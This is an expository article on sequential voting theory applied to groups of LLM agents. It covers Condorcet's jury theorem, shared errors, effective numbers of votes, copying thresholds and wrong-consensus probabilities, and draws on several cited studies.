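# Copied Votes and Wrong Consensus: What Sequential Voting Theory Says About Groups of Agents

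## Independent votes, shared errors and copied votes

In sequential voting, a group reaches an answer by having members reply one after another, with later members able to see some or all of the earlier replies. In a blind vote, no member sees another's answer before giving its own. The mathematics of blind votes goes back to a 1785 essay by the Marquis de Condorcet. Formal economic work on what people learn from watching each other's choices dates mainly from the early 1990s, according to *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021). Voters now also include AI agents, which are programs built around a large language model (LLM). These agents often read each other's output before answering.

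In a typical case, fifty agents answer a yes/no question, such as whether a contract lets a tenant leave early, and each sees the earlier answers before giving its own. Forty-eight answer yes and two answer no, and someone has to decide whether to act on the yes. The tally alone doesn't show whether the forty-eight worked out the answer separately or mostly repeated the first few answers. If they worked separately, there is little left to decide, but if most of them copied, the decision-maker has little more than the opinions of the first few agents.

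### What a blind vote is worth

The standard against which to judge such a tally is Condorcet's jury theorem. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, lists its assumptions. There are exactly two options, and every voter picks one of them. All voters have the same probability of being right, and that probability is above one half. Finally, the votes are independent: neither the other voters nor any outside factor influences how a voter chooses. Write q for the blind accuracy, the probability that an agent answers correctly when it sees no other answers. For an odd number n of voters, the probability that the majority is right is then

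$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, q^k (1-q)^{n-k}$$

which adds up the chances of every outcome in which more than half the votes are correct. The theorem is that this probability rises as n grows, and tends to 1.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains the result with a coin biased towards the truth. Each vote is one toss. With few tosses, the wrong side can easily win the majority, but as the number of tosses grows, the share of correct ones settles near q, which is more than half.

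A second explanation shows where the gain comes from. Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, take an odd panel and add two voters. The newcomers can change the result only when a single vote separates the two sides. They overturn a correct majority if both are wrong, and they rescue an incorrect one if both are right. Setting these chances against each other, with n = 2m + 1, gives a net gain of

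$$\binom{n}{m}\,[q(1-q)]^{m+1}(2q-1)$$

Everything in this expression is positive except possibly the last factor, which is positive exactly when q is above one half.

The running example from here on uses q = 0.7, so each voter is right 70% of the time. Going from one voter to three independent voters adds 0.21 × 0.4 = 0.084, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With 11 voters, the majority is right about 92% of the time, and with 101 it is wrong on roughly 13 questions in a million.

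Under the same formula, adding voters makes the majority less accurate when q is below one half. With q = 0.4, a majority vote among 11 agents is right only 25% of the time, and one among 101 agents only 2%, so it would be better to ask a single agent. It is therefore worth checking competence before adding voters. *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Romaniega Sancho, 2021) shows that if each voter's accuracy is drawn separately from a distribution that favours neither competence nor incompetence, the probability that the theorem's conclusion holds is zero. This result applies when nothing is known about the voters, so a record of tested accuracy above one half removes the worry, at least for questions like the tested ones.

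Suppose the fifty votes in a 48 to 2 split were independent and both answers were equally likely beforehand. Each vote for the leading answer then multiplies the odds in its favour by q/(1 − q), and each vote against divides them by the same amount. For a given q, the odds therefore depend only on the lead, the number of votes by which one answer is ahead. Here the lead is 46, and with q = 0.7 the odds are (7/3)⁴⁶, or more than 80 million billion to one.

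But a tally like this is very unlikely for independent agents who are each right 70% of the time. They should split about 35 to 15, and at least 48 of them would be right on only four or five questions in a million. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often a panel should visibly disagree, which they define as at least two votes on each side. With twenty independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certainly correct, yet the panel still visibly disagrees on about 61% of questions. A larger independent panel with the same accuracy would be near-unanimous even less often.

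So a very lopsided result needs an explanation. One explanation is that the question was easy. If fifty agents vote independently and each has a 95% chance of being right on it, 48 or more will vote correctly more than half the time. The other explanation is that the votes were not independent, which can happen in two quite different ways.

### Errors that agents share before they look at each other

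The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that votes can be dependent even when no voter influences another. Voters who never meet may still have read the same misleading witness report or learned the same faulty method, and such common causes make their votes correlated. A shared error is a mistake that many agents make on the same question without seeing each other's votes, because they have training, evidence or methods in common.

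A small example shows how much shared errors can reduce a majority's accuracy. Suppose that 80% of questions are straightforward, and each agent gets them right with probability 0.8, while 20% contain a trap, and each agent gets those right with probability 0.3. The agents answer each question separately, and their blind accuracy averaged over all questions is still 0.7. With independent errors, a majority of 11 would be right about 92% of the time and a majority of 101 almost always. Here they are right about 81% and 80% of the time. The larger panel does slightly worse because it gets nearly every straightforward question right and nearly every trap question wrong. Adding more agents of the same kind to it would not raise its accuracy above 80%.

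LLMs provide many real examples of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models and found two from different companies, with no publicly stated link, that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Those questions made up about 22% of the test. More accurate models also made more similar errors, so switching to better models may not fix the problem.

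*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern on multiple-choice legal questions. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 0.843, below the best single model's 0.905, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

The 87% is better evidence of shared error, because a panel can lose to its best member just because the other members are weaker. In an example from Romaniega Sancho, five independent voters with accuracies of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 reach only 0.877 by majority. On a yes/no question, two agents who are both wrong must have given the same answer, so a figure like the 87% would not be evidence of shared error. The only sign of it would be that agents make mistakes on the same questions more often than chance would produce.

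### Votes that agents copy

Copying differs from shared errors because the voting procedure creates it. Suppose the fifty agents share no errors and each has a 0.7 probability of being right when answering alone. The first five vote without seeing any other votes. The other forty-five see the running tally and vote for whichever answer is ahead.

On 44% of questions, the first five votes split three to two, and the final tally is 48 to 2. Two of the five votes on each side cancel out, which leaves one vote's worth of evidence, so the winning answer is right 70% of the time, as often as a single agent's answer. Treating the same tally as fifty independent votes gave odds of 80 million billion to one that the winning answer was right.

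The forty-five agents that copied acted reasonably. Over all questions, the majority of the first five is right about 84% of the time, so each copying agent does better than the 70% it would get alone. But the group does worse than if all fifty had voted blind, when its majority would have been right over 99% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe this as an information externality, because an agent that follows its predecessors may improve its own answer but gives later agents no new information.

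Records of individual accuracy may not reveal the copying either. In the opinion-leader model that Karge analyses, each voter adopts a leader's choice with probability π and otherwise relies on its own judgement. If the leader is exactly as accurate as the voters, every voter's accuracy stays at q. But any two voters both follow the leader, and so vote identically, with probability π². The correlation between their votes is therefore π², or 0.25 when π = 0.5.

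Work on panels of LLMs often mentions both causes together. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026), for instance, describes "confabulation consensus", in which many agents settle on the same wrong answer with similar reasoning, and attributes it to shared pretraining, anchoring on the prompt and interaction between the agents. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) models the two causes separately. One model covers hidden factors that the judges have in common, and the other covers judges whose verdicts affect each other. The paper proves that majority voting can fall short of the best possible rule under both models.

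I think the separation is worth keeping for a practical reason: hiding the earlier answers stops copying and does nothing about shared error.

Shared errors and copying also combine. On one of the trap questions above, the first five agents would have a wrong majority about 84% of the time, and the next forty-five would copy it.

### The vocabulary of a vote in sequence

In a sequential vote, agents answer one after another, and later agents see some or all earlier answers. The simplest copying agent is a majority follower, which votes for whichever answer is ahead among the votes it can see and breaks ties with a fair coin toss. Hisakado and Mori (2011), in *Digital herders and phase transition in a voting model*, call such voters "digital herders" and mix them at random with independents, who ignore the tally and are right with probability q. The copying share, p, is the fraction of votes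 cast by followers. In the example of the fifty, p is 45/50, or 0.9, but the independents all voted first instead of being mixed in at random.

An information cascade is a run of votes in which each agent's choice no longer depends on its own evidence. This can happen even to an agent that reasons perfectly well. In the simplest model that Bikhchandani and colleagues present, a lead of two votes outweighs the next agent's private evidence. A majority follower, by contrast, goes along with a lead of one and never consults its own evidence unless someone forces it to. In both cases, a person reading the tally learns nothing about the question from the agent's vote.

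In one version of that model, each agent sees its predecessors' evidence as well as their choices, so the evidence accumulates and the group eventually settles on the right answer. Problems arise when agents see only the choices, because a "yes" looks the same whether the agent examined the contract or followed the tally.

A wrong consensus is a large, lasting majority for the incorrect answer. Requiring the majority to last excludes brief swings early in a vote, when two or three votes can make up most of the tally. *From Spark to Fire* (2026), a study of how errors spread among cooperating LLM agents, includes the same condition in its definition by requiring a running measure of the error to stay above a preset threshold for a set number of consecutive rounds. Copied votes and shared errors both make a tally less informative than its size suggests, so statisticians also use an effective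 number of votes, which is the number of independent votes whose vote share would vary as much as that of the actual, correlated votes.

### Where AI systems vote this way

Sequential voting usually arises unintentionally, when agents read a common log or memory. One agent writes down a conclusion, and the next retrieves it and treats it as a premise. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this route, including cases where agents store an unverified claim and later reuse it. An agent that reads five entries in favour of "yes" is in much the same position as a voter looking at a tally, even though no agent formally votes.

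Sometimes agents see an explicit tally of earlier votes. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had LLM agents choose four songs from a list of 48 titles, read the lyrics and decide which to recommend. Every recommendation raised a count that the next agent saw. In one version the list was in random order. In another the most recommended songs were at the top, so popularity also affected which songs an agent was likely to open. Because there is no correct song to recommend, the study compared the results with those of 1,440 agents of the same model that saw no counts. Ranking systems and automated evaluations that display earlier scores have the same structure.

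Chains of reviewers are the third common case. A first agent drafts an answer, a second checks it, and a third checks the draft together with the second agent's comments. *From Spark to Fire* describes how a wrong premise passes down such a chain as agents reuse the context they receive, so approvals that look like separate votes may all depend on one reading of the contract.

Failures of this kind appear in the logs of working systems. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted logs of failed runs by cause and put 2,677 of them under flawed consensus or decision-making. In 1,053, agents agreed because others agreed, or treated the consensus itself as evidence without checking it. In 571, an early answer or a dominant advocate set the group's course, and later rounds did not change it. These counts cover only failures, and a log can fall under more than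 one category, so they don't show how often sequential votes go wrong.

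## Estimating how many mistakes the agents share before they see each other

Shared errors limit a group's accuracy even when no agent copies another, so anyone arranging a vote should estimate them first. The estimate has to come from answers the agents give before seeing each other's votes, because after that a common mistake may only mean that one agent followed another.

### Marking and correlating blind answers

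The procedure starts with questions whose answers are known, as similar as possible to those the group will face. Every agent answers all of them blind and gets a 1 for each wrong answer and a 0 for each right one. For each pair of agents, one then calculates the ordinary correlation between the two columns of marks. If both agents have error rate e, and both are wrong on a share b of the questions, the correlation is

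$$r = \frac{b - e^2}{e(1-e)}$$

Two agents that are each wrong on 30% of questions would both be wrong on 9% if their errors were independent. If they are both wrong on 18%, the correlation between their errors is 0.09/0.21, or about 0.43.

Averaging over all pairs gives a mean correlation r̄, and the effective number of votes among n agents is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,\bar r}$$

Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, derives this by matching variances. With n agents of accuracy q, the share of correct votes has variance

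$$\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,\bar r\,q(1-q)$$

while m independent votes would give q(1 − q)/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the formula. The first term of the variance shrinks as agents join and the second does not, so the effective number never exceeds 1/r̄. With a correlation of 0.43, fifty agents have about 2.3 effective votes, and a million would have no more.

The number measures how much the vote share varies from one question to the next, so it is useful for error bars. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten LLM judges compare pairs of responses and tested whether the judges favoured one side. On sets of 100 pairs from one category, a test that treated all 1,000 votes as separate observations found a significant difference in 79% of sets, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair once.

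### Where a large blind majority goes wrong

How often the majority is right depends on how the errors are spread over questions. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, imagine a government that asks a group of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and prevents them from talking to each other. The economists still have common causes of error, such as the same misleading bank data, the same theories, or even weather that gives them all a headache. But if these shared circumstances are held fixed, only causes private to each economist still vary, so their remaining errors are independent.

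Each question, together with its circumstances, therefore has its own accuracy a, the probability that an agent gets that particular question right when voting blind. By the jury theorem, a very large majority gets the question right if a is above one half and wrong if it is below. Over all questions, the accuracy of a very large group tends to

$$\Pr\left(a > \tfrac12\right) + \tfrac12 \Pr\left(a = \tfrac12\right)$$

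This assumes that all agents are equally good at a given question. If they differ, their average accuracy on that question replaces a. Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem builds on Krishna Ladha's 1990s work on correlated votes and generalises his 1993 theorem for interchangeable voters.

Suppose that agents are right with probability 0.85 on 80% of questions and with probability 0.10 on the other 20%. This is a harsher version of the trap questions in the previous section. The average accuracy is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.70, as in the running example. Two agents are both wrong on 18% of questions, so their correlation is 0.43, as calculated above. A blind majority of 11 is right 79.8% of the time, and no larger group gets past 80%. On the bad 20% of questions, about 90% of the votes are wrong, so fifty agents would typically split 45 to 5 for the wrong answer before any copying adds to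 the lead.

The wrong verdicts in this example are also more lopsided than the right ones. On the other questions, the same fifty agents would typically split about 42 to 8. If their blind tally were 48 to 2, the leading answer would be right only about 37% of the time.

Adding voters can even lower a group's accuracy. Dietrich and Spiekermann give a case in which half the questions are easy, with accuracy 0.99, and half are slightly misleading, with accuracy 0.49. One voter is right 74% of the time. A small group does about as well, because its majority is still right almost half the time on misleading questions. A very large group gets nearly all the misleading questions wrong and is right only 50% of the time overall. To rule this out, the theorem assumes that an accuracy of 0.5 + x is at least as likely as an accuracy of 0.5 − x, for every positive x. Larger groups then do at least as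 well as smaller ones, although their accuracy still levels off below 100% if some questions are misleading.

The effective number of votes doesn't show where that limit lies. The three groups below all have an average accuracy of 0.70.

| Blind accuracy by type of question | Correlation | Most effective votes possible | Very large blind majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 on 80%, 0.10 on 20% | 0.43 | 2.3 | 80% |
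| 0.80 on 80%, 0.30 on 20% | 0.19 | 5.3 | 80% |
| 1.00 on one third, 0.55 on two thirds | 0.21 | 4.7 | 100% |

The group in the last row has more strongly correlated errors than the one above it, yet its majority can approach 100% accuracy with many voters, because the group's accuracy never drops below one half on any question. Kaniovski (2008) shows with two theorems on juries that the effect of correlation depends on the distribution of votes. In one, positive correlation lowers the jury's accuracy, and in the other, a family of distributions leaves it unchanged.

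Calculating a majority's accuracy from a correlation therefore requires a further assumption about how difficulty varies across questions. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a beta-binomial model, which draws each question's accuracy from a smooth beta distribution. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) uses a model with a normally distributed shared factor. With the average accuracy and correlation from the first row, both models give an error rate of about 26% for a majority vote in a very large group, compared with 20% in the two-type example.

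In the common-cause model, if accuracy is at least one half on every question, the correlation can't exceed (q − ½)/q, which is 0.29 for q = 0.7. A higher correlation therefore means that some questions mislead most of the agents.

A more direct method is to look at each test question separately. The share of questions that fewer than half the agents answer correctly estimates how often a large group of such agents would be wrong. With only nine or ten agents the estimate is rough, because even when each agent has a 55% chance of answering a question correctly, the majority will often be wrong by chance.

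### Nine judges and about two effective votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the correlation method to nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each model read a premise and a hypothesis and decided whether the premise implied the hypothesis, contradicted it or left it open. The 1,000 items came from the MNLI dataset, and 100 people had labeled each one. Kohli drew equal numbers of items with low, medium and high disagreement among the labelers, and counted a model as wrong when its answer differed from the majority label.

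The models' error rates ranged from 28% to 36%. Correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.161 to 0.603, with a mean of 0.391, which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. The majority vote of the nine models was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single model was right on 71.8%.

To predict how accurate independent judges would have been, Kohli estimated how often each model confused each label with each other label, separately for three levels of human disagreement. A simulation then drew the nine votes independently from those rates, and its majority was right about 94% of the time. The simulation accounts for some questions being harder than others only to the extent that people disagree about them. A question that people find easy but models tend to get wrong therefore counts towards the 22-point gap, and is another common cause in Dietrich and Spiekermann's terms.

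All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was right on 290 of them, or 90.9%. Independent judges with the same error rates would be wrong on about 0.02% of their unanimous answers, but the models were wrong on 9.1%. Unanimous answers were still more likely to be right, since accuracy on the remaining items was 63.1%.

This test treats the majority opinion as the truth, which is a weakness. People disagreed strongly on a third of the items, and a model that differs from the majority on those may just have a defensible reading. If all nine models share that reading, the method records nine shared errors. The data show some sign of this. When all nine were wrong, about half of the confusions came from choosing "contradiction" too readily, which could reflect a different idea of what counts as a contradiction as much as a failure of reasoning.

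Two checks suggest that the labels don't explain the whole result. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was still only 2.67. Kohli also ran the nine models on RewardBench, where they choose the better of two responses and the labels don't depend on a vote among annotators. The results for all four datasets were as follows.

| Dataset | Mean correlation | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single model | Predicted if independent |
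|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

RewardBench has the fewest effective votes and the most accurate majority, so here too the effective number is no guide to accuracy.

### Errors in the answer key

Estimates of shared error depend on an accurate answer key, because a wrong key makes every agent that knows the right answer look mistaken. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 models in its sample missed, and found cases where the models agreed because the test was flawed. Random mistakes in the key seem to do less harm. When Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of their reference labels at random, the mean correlation moved only from 0.208 to 0.226.

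Letting another model write the answer key causes the opposite problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* used some models to grade others and found that each judge overrated models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. A key written by a model will also accept the mistakes that the model shares with the agents, so those mistakes aren't counted.

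### Other measurements, and whether different models help

The same paper gives the broadest evidence that models from different companies make the same errors. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that both missed a question chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13%. Random picking is a low baseline, since some wrong options are more tempting than others to anyone. These percentages can't be used in the formula for effective votes, because they don't measure how often two models miss the same question.

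Having the same developer raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2 on the smaller one, which is little compared with the agreement between unrelated models. Kohli found much the same. Pairs from the same developer had correlations of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different developers. A panel with only the best model from each of the seven developers had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the original panel of nine models had.

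Repeated runs of one model add even less. Li and Hai collected 174,384 blind votes from 28 models on four yes/no tasks: checking facts, mathematical solutions, code and the truth of common claims. They report latent correlations, which are correlations between the hidden scores behind the votes and are higher than correlations between the votes themselves. The median latent correlation between two runs of the same model was 1.00. The average for openly available models from different families was about 0.6, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.39 between votes when accuracy is 0.7. Under Li and Hai's model, the majority of an unlimited number of such agents would still be wrong on about 25% of questions, compared with 30% for one agent.

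How much repeated runs agree depends on the task. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran up to thirty copies of one small model. Before the copies exchanged anything, their measured agreement was 0.97 on hard multiple-choice questions and 0.51 on arithmetic problems with open answers. The measure counts agreement on right answers as well as wrong ones, so it isn't a correlation of errors. Mixing different models was the only change they tried that raised the ceiling on the team's effective size.

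Mixing models can work better when they differ greatly in ability. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, three recent leading models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) had a mean error correlation of 0.56 on 400 RewardBench pairs, or 1.41 effective votes. The mean correlation was 0.20 among five small open models, and only 0.07 between leading and small models. Agents with very different error rates can't have perfectly correlated errors, but 0.07 is still low compared with the maximum possible at these rates, which is about 0.4. A panel of six leading and five small models had 3.83 effective votes, but its majority was right on 91.5% of the pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% against 68.0%. Adding weaker voters helps only if the extra independence raises the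 panel's accuracy by more than their errors lower it, and that has to be tested on the task in question.

### Whether better weighting helps

If the voters can't be changed, counting their votes differently might help. Kohli tried weighting each model by its accuracy on other items, which raised the MNLI result from 72.0% to 72.2%. A standard method that estimates each judge's reliability without an answer key lowered it to 70.7%. Across the four datasets, neither method closed more than 11% of the gap to the result predicted for independent voters. Weights based on the correlations themselves closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority on AlphaNLI. Just leaving out Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors overlapped heavily with those of two other models, raised the MNLI result by 1.3 points.

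Li and Hai asked how many approvals a panel should require when wrong approvals and wrong rejections cause different losses. Simple majority had an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. Choosing the threshold based on those different losses, while assuming independent errors, reduced the average to 52.50. Also accounting for the measured correlations reduced it only a little further, to 50.77, so most of the improvement came from treating the two kinds of error differently.

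Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme could extract a third independent vote from such a panel. The effective number doesn't support a claim that strong, because it describes the variance of the vote share and not everything the votes might reveal. In the 80/20 example, someone who knew the two accuracies exactly could be right almost every time by accepting the leading answer if it had 85% of thousands of blind votes and reversing the verdict if it had 90%.

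Real questions don't come in two types with known accuracies, and the rule would fail if the figures shifted by a few points. Li and Hai prove that in their model, where difficulty varies smoothly and errors are correlated whichever answer is correct, every rule that uses only the votes leaves some error, however many agents there are.

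## Calculating the outcome when agents follow the majority so far

When agents vote in sequence and some follow the majority so far, the group can settle on the wrong answer and stay there, even if its members don't share errors. Hisakado and Mori built their model of independents and majority followers to study this. If all earlier votes are visible, the blind accuracy q and the copying share p are enough to calculate how often this happens and how large the wrong majority will be.

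### Two places where the vote can settle

Each new voter in the model is a majority follower with probability p and an independent otherwise. Suppose the correct answer is ahead. Every follower then votes for it, and so does a fraction q of the independents, so the next vote is correct with probability

$$b = p + (1-p)q$$

If the wrong answer is ahead, only independents can vote correctly, and the probability falls to

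$$a = (1-p)q$$

(The letters a and b had other meanings in the previous section. From here on they are an agent's accuracy when it sees a wrong lead and a right lead.)

If one answer stays ahead for good, the share of correct votes settles at a or b, which are 94% and 14% when q = 0.7 and p = 0.8. The same agents, answering the same kind of question, can end up at either share.

The lower outcome isn't always possible. A wrong answer can stay ahead only if it keeps receiving more than half of the new votes, which requires (1 − p)q to be below one half. Solving for p gives the threshold

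$$p_c = 1 - \frac{1}{2q}$$

For q = 0.7, this threshold is 0.286. If the share of followers is lower, the independent agents alone eventually cast enough correct votes to overturn any wrong lead. If it is higher, the majority can end up either right or wrong.

With more accurate independent agents, a group can have more copying and still recover from a wrong lead. The threshold for the share of votes cast by followers is 0.17 for q = 0.6, 0.44 for q = 0.9, and 0.5 when independents are always right. If followers cast more than half the votes, even independents who are always right cannot correct a wrong lead.

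Below the threshold, copying increases the share of correct votes. With p = 0.2, the share settles at 76%, compared with 70% in a blind vote, because all the followers end up voting correctly. Hisakado and Mori find that the average share rises with p up to the threshold and falls beyond it. At q = 0.7, it peaks at about 79%.

### A test that needs only one number

Equivalently, a wrong majority can last only if an agent that sees a wrong lead answers correctly less than half the time. This version of the threshold is more useful in practice because it doesn't require sorting agents into followers and independents. If the voting order is random, a group in which 30% of agents always follow gives the same result as one in which every agent follows 30% of the time. One can measure accuracy under a wrong lead by showing agents a false tally on questions with known answers and counting how often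 they still answer correctly.

Wrong leads can disappear in the long run even when they sway agents quite a lot. For example, an agent whose accuracy drops from 70% when it answers alone to 56% when it sees a wrong lead is copying the majority a fifth of the time, which is not enough to make wrong leads permanent.

This may take many votes, however. With a = 0.56, each vote reduces a wrong lead by 0.56 − 0.44 = 0.12 on average. A wrong lead of six therefore takes about fifty more votes to disappear, and a panel of fifty agents may finish voting before then. The threshold determines whether a wrong majority would last indefinitely, so a short vote can still end with a wrong majority when p is below the threshold.

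### How often the wrong answer wins

Above the threshold, Hisakado and Mori find the chance of each outcome by drawing the vote as a path on a grid, with a step right for each correct vote and a step up for each wrong one, and counting the paths according to how often they meet the diagonal. A shorter method is to track only the lead, which follows a random walk, going up or down by one with each vote.

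Start with a wrong lead of one vote, and let x be the probability that it ever disappears. The next vote is correct with probability a, and then the vote is tied. Otherwise the lead grows to two. To disappear from there, it must first fall back to one and then to zero, and each of these has probability x. So

$$x = a + (1-a)x^2$$

This equation has two solutions, 1 and a/(1 − a). When a is below one half, the second applies, so the wrong lead lasts forever with probability 1 − a/(1 − a) = (1 − 2a)/(1 − a). By the same argument, a right lead of one lasts forever with probability (2b − 1)/b.

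Now go back to a tie, and suppose that agents use their own judgement when there is no lead to follow. The very first vote is cast in this situation. The probability that the next vote is wrong and the wrong answer then stays ahead for good is

$$W = (1-q)\,\frac{1-2a}{1-a}$$

and the probability that the next vote is right and the right answer stays ahead for good is

$$R = q\,\frac{2b-1}{b}$$

If neither happens, the vote returns to a tie and everything starts again. The chance that the wrong answer eventually wins is therefore

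$$\frac{W}{W+R}$$

For q = 0.7 and p = 0.5, a is 0.35 and b is 0.85. Then W = 0.3 × 0.30/0.65 = 0.138 and R = 0.7 × 0.70/0.85 = 0.576, so the chance of a lasting wrong majority is 0.138/0.715, or 19%. The table gives the results for other copying shares.

| Copying share p | Accuracy when shown a wrong lead | Chance of a lasting wrong majority | Wrong votes when that happens | Correct votes, averaged over all questions |
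|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.56 | none | – | 76% |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 2% | 51% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 19% | 65% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 0.14 | 28% | 86% | 72% |
| 0.95 | 0.035 | 30% | 96.5% | 70% |

As p approaches 1, the chance of a wrong majority approaches 1 − q, the chance that a single agent is wrong. This happens because, with heavy copying, the first agent's answer nearly always stays ahead. In the random walk, the probability that the vote never returns to a tie after the first vote is W + R, which is 71% at p = 0.5, 91% at p = 0.8, and 98% at p = 0.95. The group is therefore about as reliable as its first voter, but its tally is nearly unanimous whether that voter was right or wrong.

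Records of individual accuracy again don't show the loss in group accuracy. Even at p = 0.8, an average agent is right on 72% of questions, slightly more often than it would be alone. The majority verdict is also right 72% of the time, but a large blind vote by the same agents would almost always be right.

A wrong lead can also become hard to reverse after very few votes. The lead can only shrink one vote at a time, so a wrong lead of k votes disappears with probability (a/(1 − a))ᵏ. At p = 0.8, that is 16% for a lead of one and under 3% for a lead of two. At p = 0.5, a lead of two still has a 29% chance of disappearing, and the chance falls below 5% only when the lead reaches five.

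*Effective group size of majority vote accuracy in sequential decision-making* (Sekiguchi and Ohtsuki, 2015) describes Boland's 1989 proof that, in the opinion-leader model from the first section, a large group is almost always right if the copying probability is below 1 − 1/(2q), and only as accurate as its leader if it is above. The sequential vote has the same threshold for the same reason, since each voter is right with probability (1 − p)q when the leader is wrong. But the error rate of the group with a leader jumps from zero to 30% as soon as copying passes the threshold, while in the sequential vote it climbs gradually. Just above the threshold, most early wrong leads still disappear, so no single early vote has as much influence as a leader.

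### What agents do at a tie

The figures in the table depend on agents thinking for themselves when the vote is tied. In Hisakado and Mori's version, followers toss a fair coin instead. At p = 0.8, the first vote is then right with probability 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.54. Replacing q with 0.54 in the formula for R, and 1 − q with 0.46 in the formula for W, raises the chance of a wrong majority from 28% to 43%.

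The difference between the two tie rules is largest when the independents are excellent. Suppose the independents are never wrong. If followers are equally good and use their own judgement at a tie, the first vote is always right and everyone follows it. If followers toss a coin at a tie, a group with p = 0.8 ends with a wrong majority one time in three. In those cases 80% of the votes are wrong, and all the wrong votes come from followers.

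The coin toss suits followers with no opinion of their own, such as people who don't know the answer to a quiz question. An LLM agent that sees no earlier answers will normally try to answer the question itself, so the version in which followers use their own judgement seems the better default for LLM agents. That version could still be too optimistic if agents make less effort when they expect others to check the answer.

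### Copying in proportion to the votes

A majority follower responds the same way to a lead of one vote as to a lead of forty, but many agents probably don't. *Phase transition and information cascade in a voting model* (Hisakado and Mori, 2009) considers copiers that choose an answer with probability equal to its share of the earlier votes, so an answer with 60% of the votes is chosen with probability 0.6. This is equivalent to copying the vote of one earlier voter picked at random.

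To compare different kinds of copying, let Z be the share of correct votes so far, and let F(Z) be the probability that the next vote is correct. After t votes, the next one changes the share by an average of

$$\frac{F(Z)-Z}{t+1}$$

The share therefore rises when F(Z) is above Z and falls when it is below, and it can settle only where the two are equal. With majority followers, F(Z) jumps from a to b at Z = ½, which leaves room for two resting places. With proportional copying,

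$$F(Z) = pZ + (1-p)q$$

and the only place where this equals Z is Z = q. However many copiers there are, as long as p is below 1, the share of correct votes ends up at 70% in the running example. There is no wrong consensus.

This also shows that the test above works in one direction only. With p = 0.9, a proportional copier facing a unanimous wrong tally answers correctly 7% of the time, far less than half, but the wrong majority still can't last forever. As soon as a few independents have voted correctly, copiers become a little more likely to do the same. To predict a lasting wrong majority, we need to know how agents respond to small and moderate leads as well as overwhelming ones.

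Proportional copying makes the vote share converge more slowly. Hisakado and Mori find that when p is below one half, the variance of the vote share still falls in proportion to 1/t, as in a blind vote, but is larger by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2p). A large group with p = 0.25 therefore has about the same variance as a blind vote by a group half its size. At p = ½ the variance falls only as (log t)/t, and above that as t to the power 2p − 2.

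For p = 0.8, an early deviation from the 70% share shrinks on average as t to the power −0.2, so halving it takes 32 times as many votes. If eight of the first ten votes are wrong, the expected share of correct votes is still only about a third after fifty votes, and it reaches one half only after nearly a thousand. The theorem that the share returns to q is therefore of little use for a panel of fifty.

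Sekiguchi and Ohtsuki simulate how this kind of imitation affects a group of realistic size. In each step, a randomly chosen undecided voter either makes up its own mind or, with probability s, tries to copy a random member of the group. If that member hasn't voted yet, the voter stays undecided. They define the effective group size as the number of independent voters whose majority vote would be equally accurate. This differs from the effective number of votes in the previous section, which compares the variance of vote shares.

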